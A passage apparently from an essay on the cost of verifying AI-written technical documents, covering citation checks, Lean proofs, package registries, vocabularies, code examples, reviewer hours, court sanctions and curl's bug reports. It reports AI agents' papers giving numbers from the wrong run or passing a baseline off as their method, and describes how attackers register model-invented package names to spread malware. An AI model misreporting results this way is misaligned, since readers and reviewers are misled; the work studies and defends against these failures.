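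A number can pass these tests and still come from a different experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined papers by AI agents that had worked on open research problems and saved all their files. The researchers traced numbers from 18 of these papers and found 53 that the files did not support. Six were missing from the files, and the other 47 were there but came from the wrong run, metric or experiment. One paper reported a baseline's score as the score of the proposed method, and another gave the result of a single run as the average of three. A third reported a cost multiplier of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the time in seconds that a step had taken. A reviewer who searched the files for such a number would find it and might accept it, so it is better to ask the author which run produced the number.

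Reproducing a result takes more than tracing it. For the 30% figure, the reviewer needs the test messages, the software that encodes them in both formats, and the settings. Running the author's software on the author's messages shows whether the figure follows from those materials, but not whether other people's messages will shrink as much. If the author chose messages with many repeated fields, a reviewer who tries ordinary traffic might get 10%. Many authors do not supply enough for either test, so the reviewer has to request the materials or accept the author's word. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research on AI and computational science showing that readers can rarely regenerate published results from the information provided.

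Comparisons take more work to check than to write. "Faster than existing formats" implies that somebody tested all the formats on the same machine with the same data, and the reviewer should ask to see the results. "No existing format does this" is even harder to check, because a search can't prove that no such format exists.

Language models tend to exaggerate what earlier work has done when a reviewer asks whether a proposal is new. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested recent systems from OpenAI and Anthropic on 40 questions from newly accepted papers, and hid those papers from the search. In 43 cases a system described an earlier paper as nearly answering the question, and in 34 of them it was wrong. When asked to check each paper separately, the systems themselves rejected 31 of those 34 descriptions. Reviewers should therefore open the earlier paper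 before accepting a model's claim that a proposal isn't new.

### Machine-checked proof

A computer can do nearly all the checking of a mathematical claim if its proof is written in Lean. Lean is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program can check whether every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, and reject the proof if any step doesn't.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second, day and night. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as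 correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

Even when Lean has checked a proof, people still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it, because Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement, not that the statement means what its author says it means. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, where *s* is a complex number. The sum has a finite value only if the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other values of *s* by a standard method. The hypothesis is that the extended function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

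Suppose that an author defined the function only where the sum has a finite value. The function has no zeros there, so the statement that all its zeros have real part 1/2 would be vacuously true, and Lean would accept a proof only a few lines long. A reader also has to check the list of axioms, which Lean can print, in case the author has assumed something that amounts to the conclusion.

A longer proof does not require more of this reading. On 25 November a shorter version, of 76,000 lines, appeared, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). If the two versions prove the same statement, a reader has the same few definitions to check in either. Mathematicians may take much longer to understand why the hypothesis is true.

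Most claims in a technical document can't be settled by a proof or a test. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) contrasts things that are easy to verify, such as a formalized proof or whether code passes a specific test, with things that are hard to verify, such as whether code fulfils its specification. A protocol's designers may be able to prove that no attacker can learn a secret key, but the proof covers only the attackers their definitions describe. A reviewer must still judge whether real attackers fit those definitions. The claim "messages become 30% smaller" depends on which messages people will send, and no definition can settle that.

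There are also no fixed rules for deciding whether a source supports a sentence. Cunningham predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing that several language models have verified their factual claims and logic. That might well be useful, but a language model's approval is a judgement, not a proof. Jeong's two judges put the share of wrong papers at 15.9% and 10.6% in the same audit, whereas two copies of the proof checker Lean will return the same result for the same proof.

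## Names that must exist in a registry, and examples that must run

Checking whether a name exists takes less judgement than checking whether a source supports a sentence, because a reviewer can look the name up in a registry. Two of the 30 registry names in the sample document don't appear in any registry. To find them, a reviewer has to know which registry to check for each name and how to search it. Some names shouldn't be trusted even though they are registered.

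The existence check applies only to names that a document borrows from elsewhere. A new standard usually defines some names of its own, which no registry can have yet, so a reviewer may have to ask the author which names are new.

### Software packages

Python's package registry is the Python Package Index (PyPI), and JavaScript's is npm. A reviewer can look for a package's page on the registry's site or have a program request its record. The server returns the code 200 if the package exists and 404 if it doesn't. A timeout or server error doesn't show whether the package exists, so the program has to try again.

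Some languages have no single list like this. A Go package usually takes its name from the web address of its code, so the reviewer has to check whether the address works. *Secure or Suspect?* found that most of the addresses its models gave on sites other than GitHub were also invented, and that one recommended package name was the phrase "your package name".

The text around a package name doesn't help a reviewer judge whether the package exists. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes how 17 models responded to a user on a deadline who needed a particular npm package to load some settings. The package doesn't exist, but 16 of the models went along with the request. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a usage example, a set of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, described another non-existent package as Microsoft's, and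 a reader who believes that has little reason to look the package up.

The study by Spracklen and colleagues, whose figures the W3C essay credited to the wrong authors, collected 205,474 different package names invented by models from 2024 or earlier. For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the independent researcher Aleksandr Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. About half of the 39,969 questions came from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. Each model answered each question once, leaving 199,840 answers after a few were lost. Churilov's software extracted package names from install commands and from the lines of code that load packages.

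| Model | Invented share of package names | Python only | JavaScript only | Share of answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

These rates are close to the 5.2% average for commercial models in 2024. Open-weight models have changed more. They averaged 21.7% in 2024, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only one Churilov tested, does about as well as the commercial models. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per name and the lowest per answer, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. Every model invented more names for questions written by a language model than for questions from Stack Overflow, perhaps because real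 programmers tend to ask about well-known packages.

Smaller models do much worse, especially in less common languages. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters invented 12.6% of its Python packages and 44.8% of its Rust packages.

### How a correct name can fail the check

The first versions of Churilov's paper, from May 2026 onwards, reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. In November Churilov checked every name again and reduced each model's rate by about a fifth. Reviewers could make the same mistakes that raised the earlier rates.

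The most common mistake was to confuse the name used to install a package with the name used to import it. A Python programmer who wants to read YAML files installs a package called PyYAML but loads it with `import yaml`. Someone who searches PyPI for "yaml" will wrongly conclude that the author made the package up. Churilov stopped counting 296 of Claude Haiku 4.5's mentions as invented, and 189 of them were names like this. A reviewer should look up the name in the install command, or find out which package provides the imported module.

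The early versions had also relied on package lists from 2025, so they counted newer packages as invented. In November Churilov queried the live registries instead, using two methods for each. A name counted as absent only if both methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A reviewer with 30 names doesn't need to be that thorough, but checking a missing name a second way is sensible before accusing an author of inventing it.

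### Why repeated names are dangerous

Anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm under an unused name. An attacker can therefore collect names that models invent, register them, and wait for someone to install one on a model's advice. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) report in *Package Hallucinations* that when they repeated a prompt, about 45% of the invented names came back every time. This repetition helps the attacker, who would otherwise have to guess which name a model will invent next.

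Different models also invent the same names. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, down from 127 in the earlier versions. These are under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names in the study, but they account for 2,699 (about 42%) of the 6,363 times a model used an invented name. Just over half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by one character. An attacker can't register all of them, because npm reserves some groups of names for the organisations that own them and PyPI prohibits certain names.

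Invented names may repeat less often in real conversations. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which analyses code from people's chats with language models, suggests that newer models mostly invent one-off names. Churilov gave every model the same questions, which makes identical mistakes more likely.

Some invented names spread. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Bar Lanyado reports that models kept recommending a nonexistent package called huggingface-cli. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months, though some may have come from automated systems that copy new packages. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido claimed the name react-codeshift before an attacker could. A model had apparently blended the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The blended name first appeared in a set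 of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents, and agents were trying to run it.

Attackers don't seem to have exploited many of these names yet. Churilov accidentally published the list of shared names in April 2026, and it remained available until November. In about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, including one of the 104 on the list. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, but Churilov didn't inspect most of the others. Researchers may have registered some of them to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

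A package name that exists in the registry may still be unsafe, because an attacker can register an invented name. The existence check will then succeed, and Spracklen and colleagues warn that the attacker can also add convincing documentation. The registration date is harder to fake. If the package was registered after the author wrote the document, the author can't have used it, and the reviewer should not install it.

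### Numbers and parameters in internet standards

Internet protocols depend on numbers and short names that everyone has to interpret the same way, such as the 404 that a server returns for a missing page. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the registries for most of them. Each registry is a table that a reviewer can read online or download and search with a program. The reviewer has to pick the right table, since the number 6 stands for the transport protocol TCP in one and for a type of domain-name record in another.

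IANA's tables include rows for numbers that are unassigned or reserved. The table of web status codes, for example, lists 418 as "Unused". A 1998 joke standard for controlling coffee pots gave 418 a meaning, and so many programmers adopted it that nobody can safely use the number for anything else. A program that only checks whether a number appears in the table would accept 418, so the check has to include the description.

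Some ranges are reserved for private use, and IANA does not record how people use them. A proposal that needs a new public number should include a request to IANA and use a placeholder until IANA assigns one. If it gives a specific number that IANA's registry lists as unassigned, the author is probably either suggesting a value or relying on a model's guess. Two programs that use the same unassigned number for different purposes may later misread each other's messages.

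### Terms in a published vocabulary

Vocabularies are harder to check than packages because looking up a name may turn up nothing even when the name is correct. In XML, a common format for structured documents, a web address identifies each namespace, as Bourret (2000) explains in *XML Namespaces FAQ*. If two vocabularies both contain "title", the address shows which one the author means. But the address is only a label. In a draft of its rules for XML namespaces, the W3C (2002) asked for addresses that are unique and lasting, but did not expect them to lead to a schema, the file that defines the names.

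The reviewer therefore needs the publisher's own list of terms, because a real vocabulary's address can return an error page, and an address can load even if the vocabulary doesn't contain the term. Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe things like restaurants and events to search engines, has a page for each term and a complete list to download. Other publishers may provide only a specification, which the reviewer has to search.

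The following lines describe an imaginary restaurant in JSON-LD, a format that lets programs combine data from different sites. The top of the file, omitted here, makes schema.org the default vocabulary.

```json
{
  "@type": "Restaurant",
  "name": "Harbour Kitchen",
  "servesCuisine": "Seafood",
  "priceBracket": "moderate"
}
```

Schema.org defines the type Restaurant and the properties name, servesCuisine and priceRange, but it has no priceBracket. Tesseract Academy's *The open-world hole* gives priceBracket, used in place of priceRange, as an example of what a language model might write. Most software that a reviewer would normally use on a file with this error will not detect it.

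| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| JSON parser | Accepts the file | The brackets, quotation marks and commas are in the right places |
| JSON-LD processor | Accepts the file | It treats any undefined key as a term in the default vocabulary |
| Rule that every restaurant must have a name | Accepts the file | The restaurant has a name, and the rule does not cover other properties |
| Closed-world check | Reports priceBracket | The term is not on schema.org's list |

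The JSON-LD processor behaves as its designers intended. *JSON-LD 1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2020) lets an author set a default vocabulary instead of defining each key separately. The processor then adds the vocabulary's address to every key, so priceBracket becomes an address that looks like any other schema.org term. If the author defines each key individually and sets no default, the processor ignores keys it can't match, so the restaurant loses its price information and the reviewer still gets no error message.

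The rule about names also works as intended. JSON-LD is one way of writing data in the Resource Description Framework (RDF), which stores facts as statements with a subject, a property and a value. People often combine RDF data from many sources, so RDF tools assume that an unfamiliar term may be defined elsewhere (the open-world assumption). The usual language for checking RDF data is SHACL, a W3C language for writing conditions that the data must satisfy. SHACL software can test priceBracket only if one of those conditions covers it.

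### Closed-world checks

A closed-world check allows only terms on a list. The program reports every term that a file attributes to a vocabulary but that the vocabulary does not define. The restaurant example uses Restaurant, name, servesCuisine and priceBracket. The vocabulary defines the first three, so the program reports only priceBracket.

Tesseract Academy, which develops a checker of this kind, tested it on three vocabularies, including schema.org. For each vocabulary, the developers made 100 correct files and 100 copies with one or two invented terms. Ordinary SHACL conditions accepted all 300 faulty files, while the closed-world check caught them all and raised no false alarms on the correct ones. These perfect scores follow largely from the test's design, because the developers had confirmed that each invented term was missing from the vocabulary, and no SHACL condition covered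 it. The test demonstrates the gap in SHACL, but it can't show how often models invent terms, because the developers generated the terms themselves.

Tesseract Academy also used the check to train a language model, and reports that the rate of invented terms fell from 0.937 to 0.010. These are the developer's own figures for its own model, and it doesn't say in the announcement what the rate is a share of. Such a high starting rate suggests that the original model had learned little of the vocabulary, so other models may improve much less.

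SHACL's closed setting rejects any property not listed in the conditions. It would catch priceBracket and may be enough for a proposal with one small data format. But somebody has to list the permitted properties for every type of object and update the list whenever the data legitimately uses a term from another vocabulary. The setting also doesn't check whether a type such as Restaurant exists. Tesseract Academy's checker avoids most of this work by using the vocabulary's own list and ignoring terms from other namespaces.

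Checks against schema.org are older than chatbots, so a reviewer should look for an existing checker before writing one. *Verification and Validation of Semantic Annotations* (2019) describes a tool that reports each error with its severity and location in the file.

A closed-world check doesn't detect a real term used wrongly. It would accept priceRange as the property for a person's height, because the term exists. The risk is greater with numerical identifiers, since a wrong number may belong to something else. Bombieri and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, asked older models for identifiers from Wikidata, a medical classification and two biological vocabularies. Some of the wrong answers were invented identifiers, which a closed-world check would catch, and the others were real identifiers for a different concept. To catch those, the reviewer has to compare each identifier's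 official label with the document's description, just as they would open a DOI to check that it leads to the right paper.

If a proposal defines its own vocabulary, every term will be on the list, but the definitions may contradict each other. *Pitfalls in AI-Generated Ontologies* (Lisena, Plu and colleagues, 2026) lists one such fault, a category that excludes its own parent. For example, a vocabulary might classify every car as a vehicle but also specify that nothing can be both, so no car could exist without breaking a rule. Looking up the terms one by one won't reveal this contradiction, but it can be detected with software that draws logical conclusions from the definitions.

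A new standard makes later checks easier if it includes a published list of permitted values. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) gives some evidence for this. A model had to label the statements and arguments in 112 graphs, each of which maps the reasoning in a text. Three of its fields had a fixed list of values, and the model never departed from those lists. A fourth field had no list, only an instruction to use an established classification of arguments. There the model gave invalid values for 27 of the 385 arguments, spread over 24 of the graphs. The validation program could not detect them because it had no list to compare them with, and a second model that reviewed the output could not detect them either. The fourth field may also have been harder to fill in, so the missing list may not explain the whole difference.

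### Examples

The sample document also has ten examples, one of which doesn't run. An example has to pass more than one test. The following Python code starts with a list of messages, oldest first. Suppose a proposal describes the code as keeping only the latest message from each sender.

```python
messages = [("ana", "draft 1"), ("ben", "notes"), ("ana", "draft 2")]
latest = messages.unique(by="sender")
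```

The code parses because Python's grammar allows any name after the dot. But Python lists have no "unique" method, so the program stops with an error when someone runs it. The model has invented a name here too, although a package registry wouldn't list this kind of name even if it were real. The reviewer can find the mistake by running the code or checking Python's documentation.

An author who gets that error message might ask the model for a correction and receive this instead of the second line:

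```python
latest = {}
for sender, text in messages:
    latest.setdefault(sender, text)
```

This version runs and returns one message per sender, as promised, but for Ana it returns "draft 1". `setdefault` stores a message only if the sender has none yet, so the code keeps each sender's earliest message instead of the latest. Replacing the last line with `latest[sender] = text` would fix it.

A reviewer could easily miss this mistake, because the code runs, the variable has a reassuring name, and the output has the right form. If Ana had sent only one message, the faulty and corrected code would even have produced the same result. To test a description, a reviewer needs an input for which a plausible mistake would change the output, and should decide what the output ought to be before running the code.

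Mistakes of this kind were common in the older models that *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) examined. The researchers classified faults in generated code by hand and found that conflicts with the user's request were particularly frequent. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but those left in a finished document will tend to be ones that running the code didn't expose, since an author who runs the examples will fix the others.

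A reviewer should check the package names in an example before running it. In one answer to Churilov, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loaded two packages for monitoring software, `@opentelemetry/auto` and `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. Only the second exists. An outsider can't register the first because the `@opentelemetry` group already has an owner, so the code would fail. If an attacker had registered a different invented name, installing that package could run the attacker's program. It is safer to run unfamiliar examples on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or private files.

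Sample messages and data files need the same tests as code. The restaurant file parses, and software will process it, but other programs won't recognise the way it records the price range. Many protocol documents also print a digest, a string calculated from a message so that the recipient can detect changes. A model can write a string of the right length that has nothing to do with the message, and no reader could tell by looking. A reviewer can recalculate the digest with one command. Under the common method SHA-256, for example, the digest of the letters "abc" begins ba7816bf. A different result doesn't prove that the author's digest is invented, because a single extra line break in the input changes the whole digest. But in that case the document doesn't specify its input exactly, and programmers who follow it will have the same problem.

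## What it costs to check a long document by hand

A reviewer can confirm most references in a couple of minutes each and recalculate a digest with one command. Checking a long document still takes a long time because it contains so many items, and some of them, mainly the claims, take far longer to check.

To estimate the cost, take each kind of item and multiply the number of items by the time one check takes and by the hourly wage of the person who does it. Then add up the results and include the time that goes on false alarms, which are correct items that look wrong at first:

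*C* = *n*₁*t*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*t*₂*w*₂ + … + *fw*

Here *n* is the number of items of one kind, *t* the hours per check, *w* the hourly wage and *f* the hours spent clearing false alarms. The times below are assumptions for a competent reviewer who can get the sample document's sources.

| Check | Items | Minutes each | Total minutes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference exists | 60 | 2 | 120 | 4% |
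| The registry name exists | 30 | 3 | 90 | 3% |
| The example runs and does what the text says | 10 | 20 | 200 | 6% |
| The cited source supports the claim | 60 | 15 | 900 | 29% |
| A claim without a source is true | 60 | 30 | 1,800 | 58% |
| All checks | 220 | | 3,110 | 100% |

The total is just under 52 hours, or six and a half working days. Only two of those hours go to looking for non-existent references, the problem that attracts most of the publicity. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) reports that software can already search for a paper's references in 35 seconds or less, and the program in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) leaves five to ten references per paper to check by hand. Even a perfect program of this kind would only cut the total from 52 hours to 50.

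False alarms add little time. If three of the 57 real references don't turn up in the first search and each takes another ten minutes to find, the reviewer spends an extra half hour. The three references that don't exist add more time. The reviewer has to try several databases before reporting that they don't exist, and the claims that relied on them now have no source, so each claim takes 30 minutes to check instead of 15.

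In *A billion-dollar donation*, Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) valued US reviewers' time at $69.25 an hour, halfway between the pay of a postdoctoral researcher and a full professor. At that rate, the sample document costs about $3,590 to check. A journal would save only about $120 by giving the references and names to an assistant on half the wage, because they take just three and a half hours to check.

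### How measured times change the total

The best available timings are for claims, which make up 87% of the budget. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators from a professional firm in Japan each judged 1,952 claims taken from answers to questions. The 5,856 judgements took 294 hours, an average of three minutes each. For each one, an annotator read the question and the full answer, looked through up to ten candidate web pages, and recorded a verdict and the passage it was based on.

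Three minutes is probably close to the minimum, because the annotators did not have to find the pages themselves, get past a journal's paywall or follow an argument about cryptography.

*DeepFact* (2026) describes the other extreme. Its researchers asked specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports against the whole literature, and found that they slowed down and made more mistakes as soon as they left their own field. For example, a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning had trouble with a report on models that retrieve documents, though both are branches of the same subject. Specialists who had moved on from a topic were also slower with its recent literature. Checking one claim could take "hours" when the specialist's knowledge didn't match the topic, though the researchers give this as an example, not an average.

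| Assumption | Total for the sample document |
|---|---|
| All 120 claims take 3 minutes each | 13 hours |
| The 60 claims with a source take 3 minutes each | 40 hours |
| Times as first assumed | 52 hours |
| Ten of the claims without a source take 2 hours each | 67 hours |
| All 60 claims without a source take 2 hours each | 142 hours |

The total time therefore depends mostly on how well the reviewer knows the subject. Doubling the time for every reference, name and example would add less than seven hours. But if only one reviewer reads a proposal that spans several fields, some of the claims will almost certainly take two hours each to check.

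### The hours reviewers have

Aczel and colleagues looked for figures on how long a peer review takes and found only surveys. Reviewers reported an average of 8.5 hours in 2008 and 6 hours in 2009, and a median of 5 hours in 2016. The researchers chose six hours as their estimate, partly because people tend to overestimate how much they work. The *BMJ* reviewers who missed most of the planted errors had spent nearly two hours on each paper.

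A reviewer with six hours for the sample document would spend two of them reading its 40 pages at three minutes a page. The other four are enough to look up all 60 references and check eight claims against their sources. That leaves 52 more claims with a source, 60 without one, 30 names and ten examples unchecked. Three reviewers with six hours each would have 12 hours for checking after they had all read the text. Even if they divided the work perfectly, they would finish less than a quarter of it.

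Aczel and colleagues also estimated how much time peer review takes across the world's journals. They assumed three reviews for each of the 4.7 million articles published in 2020, and two for each of the 3.8 million manuscripts that journals probably rejected after review. At six hours per review, the total is 130.8 million hours. They valued the American share of that time at $1.5 billion, the Chinese share at $627 million and the British share at $391 million. These figures are rough, because the rejection rates are informed guesses and the hours are self-reported, but the researchers chose cautious values throughout and think the true cost is higher.

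The average reviewer completes 4.73 reviews a year, which take about 28 hours in total. At 52 hours each, the same reviews would take 245 hours, or six working weeks. Few universities would give their staff six weeks a year for this, and reviewers could not plausibly make up the difference by being more diligent.

### What false citations have cost in court

Lawyers bill by the hour, so courts have better records of this work than journals do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026) reports a case in southern Alabama in which a lawyer filed documents with invented cases, false quotations and other misstatements of law. The judge ordered him to pay $55,597 for the 218.9 hours the other side had spent dealing with them, and found the hours reasonable because the court had spent a similar amount of time itself.

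That makes roughly 440 hours between them, more than eight times the budget for the sample document. Most of that time can't have gone on looking things up, because the defence also had to write motions and itemise its bill, while the court issued two orders demanding an explanation and read several replies that never dealt with all of its concerns. Finding a false citation takes much less time than getting the person who filed it to correct it.

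In a smaller case from April 2026, *Williams v. Honl* (Lagesen, 2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals made two lawyers pay $8,044.25 for about 23 hours of their opponent's time. Their brief cited nine cases, and six of the citations gave quotations that did not exist or legal rules that the cases could not plausibly support. Most of the 23 hours went on drafting the reply, which the opponent would have had to write anyway. The court awarded the full amount because the first brief was beyond repair and the opponent would have to answer a second one.

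The opponent's lawyer also told the court why false citations take longer to deal with than true ones. She had searched for the missing quotations, reread the cases to see whether they stated the rules somewhere, and done further research to make sure she had not misunderstood the law. A reader can stop searching once she finds a quotation, but she has to go through the whole judgment to be confident that one is missing. The 15 minutes assumed for a support check may therefore be about right for an accurate claim but too short for a false one, so a document with false claims takes longer to check than an accurate one of the same length.

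Some awards are larger. The ABA Journal reports that a federal judge in Oregon imposed $110,000 in fines and fees on two lawyers but called the case "a notorious outlier".

### curl's bug reports

The most detailed account of how AI-written text affects its readers comes from the project behind curl, a free data-transfer program widely used on phones, cars and servers. Anyone can report a security flaw in curl, and a small team must then check whether the report is true.

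In July 2025 the curl project was receiving about two security reports a week. A fifth of them were obvious AI junk, and only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours each, which adds up to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report. With one report in twenty genuine, the team was spending 30 to 240 hours for every vulnerability it confirmed.

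curl used to pay for such reports. As Stenberg recounts in *The pressure* and the posts before it, the project had paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, and it ended the payments on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for made-up reports. The flow dropped at first. From March it came back, and this time most of the reports were good. By April they were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, and 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, as many as before the junk began (*High-Quality Chaos* (2026) gives both figures). The end of the payments may have driven some of the junk away, but it doesn't explain the good reports. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same change, so better models are the likelier cause.

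The team's workload still went up. By spring it was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July, a break it called the *curl summer of bliss*. In October, about ten reports a day arrived over one weekend and the following days, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. Two days later, the project began handling all but the most serious reports in public so that outsiders could help. Stenberg calls this part of a survival strategy in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

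An accurate vulnerability report can take more work to handle than a false one. A maintainer can close an invented report on discovering that the function it describes does not exist. If the flaw is real, someone must judge how serious it is, write a patch, work out which versions contain it, and draft a public warning. In the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg puts the assessment at "hours to days per issue" and adds that better reports take longer. Stenberg also complains in *ignore the slop* (2026) that reports are too long, with every one now running to hundreds of lines, often with repetition. Many do include a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest things for a reporter to produce.

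In November one batch arrived all at once. curl had signed up for a free scanning service run by Anthropic, which sent it 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 correctly identified bugs, but 40 of the 45 were false alarms as vulnerability reports. The team had to assess all 45 to find out which ones were real vulnerabilities. The one report that was completely wrong recommended replacing correct code with code that would have created the weakness it warned about. Thirteen days after the email, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

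Reading curl's reports was mostly a waste of time in 2025. In 2026 much of that work improves the program, and Stenberg no longer calls the reports slop, but reading them still takes more time than the team has. Time spent checking therefore can't all be counted as a loss. The 52 hours for the sample document, for example, would include finding at least six faults.

When a company buys an AI scan, reviewing the findings can cost far more than the scan itself. Stenberg's slides quote the security firm Contrast Security on a $315 scan of a program with 1.8 million lines, which produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes per finding, the review came to $128,000 before any fixes. This follows the formula above, with 1,780 hours at about $72 an hour, though the 30 minutes looks like a round assumption. A firm could reduce the bill considerably by starting with the 1,000 findings that the scan rated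 as serious.

### Surveys of wasted time at work

The broadest estimates come from companies that sell something related. In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed American desk workers about "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but is unhelpful or wrong. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, employees report spending an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes on each instance they receive. BetterUp estimates that this costs $186 a month per employee, and more than $9 million a year for an organisation with 10,000 staff.

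The two sums agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who had received such work in the past month, and BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* makes clear that it does. Then 4,000 people at $186 a month come to $8.9 million a year. BetterUp gives the sample size as 1,004 in one place and 1,150 in another. The figures are based on people's recollections of work that had annoyed them, and the firm that collected them offers help with the problem.

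In the same survey, employees thought that dealing with the bad work took about 20 minutes longer than it would have taken the sender to do the job properly. Alex Liebscher, a scientist at BetterUp, gave the journalist Katie Jacobs the same figure. If that is right, 91 of the 111 minutes the recipient spends are work the sender would otherwise have done, and only 20 are a loss to the organisation.

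Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,100 business users of AI. They spent an average of 4.5 hours a week revising or redoing AI output, and 58% spent at least three hours, according to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026). If they were correcting their own drafts before sharing them, they were doing work that reviewers wish more authors would do, although the article presents the time as lost productivity. In the same survey, 92% said that AI made them more productive.

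### Who pays

When an author saves time by not checking a document, somebody else has to spend that time checking it. In peer review, that is usually a reviewer whom the journal does not pay. The reviewer's university pays for this time through a salary, but as Aczel and colleagues point out, publishers have little reason to economise on work they get for free. The same manuscript may also be reviewed more than once. If journals that rejected a paper passed their reviews on to the next journal, and this saved one review per published article, reviewers would get back about 28 million hours a year.

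In a volunteer project, whoever feels responsible does the checking. Some members of curl's security team have only three hours a week for the project, so one of them would need 17 weeks to check the sample document.

If reviewers skip the checks, the work falls to later readers. Ten companies that implement a faulty proposal might each spend the 52 hours checking it, but more probably each will discover the faults one by one when its software fails. One thorough check before publication would serve them all, but no single reader has enough at stake to do it.

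Courts are unusual because they can make the author pay for the checking. A federal judge quoted in *Williams v. Honl* used the term "creation-response imbalance" for the problem that one side can produce a fake brief at the click of a button, while the other side and the court have to pick it apart. Repayment only partly corrects this. The court in Alabama got nothing for its own hours, and the one in Oregon chose not to ask for anything. Some penalties do go to the court. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports on a federal appeal in which two lawyers each had to pay the court $15,000, on top of their opponents' fees.

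The side that finds false citations can also have trouble recovering its costs. One New York judge had to order a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the people who had uncovered his false citations, because he had given them the "runaround" when they asked him directly (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's false citations may not recover their costs either. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that judges have begun to criticise lawyers for not reporting the other side's false citations, and in at least two cases have refused them fees or other relief. In practice this makes checking an opponent's citations a duty, and nobody will reimburse the work when the citations turn out to be fine, as they usually do.

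### The old practice of partial trust

A fair objection is that nobody ever spent 52 hours on a review. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) reports that even supervisors of doctoral theses check only a few references and trust the rest, because a thorough check of 200 would take weeks. If reviewers never spent 46 of the 52 hours, AI can't have added those hours to their workload.

The objection is right about the hours, but the number of faults among the items that reviewers leave unchecked may have risen. The sample document contains 100 references, names and examples. Suppose a reviewer has always checked 30 items at random in documents of this size. If 1% of items used to be faulty, the unchecked 70 contained 0.7 faults on average. In the sample document 6% are faulty, so the unchecked 70 would now contain 4.2 on average.

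To get back to 0.7, the reviewer would have to check 88 items instead of 30, leaving only about 12 unchecked. At an average of 4.1 minutes per item, the extra checking would take about four hours. That is a fairer estimate of the time a careless author using a language model adds to this part of a review. It is far less than 46 hours, but it would still lengthen a six-hour review by two-thirds.

For most documents the increase is probably smaller, because the 1% is an invented figure and the sample document has unusually many faults. At the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, four papers with 60 references each would contain only about one non-existent reference in total. Even without AI, medical authors misreported about 17% of the claims for which they cited a source. At that rate, eight or nine of the 52 sourced claims that a six-hour review leaves unchecked would be wrong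 even if no AI had been used.

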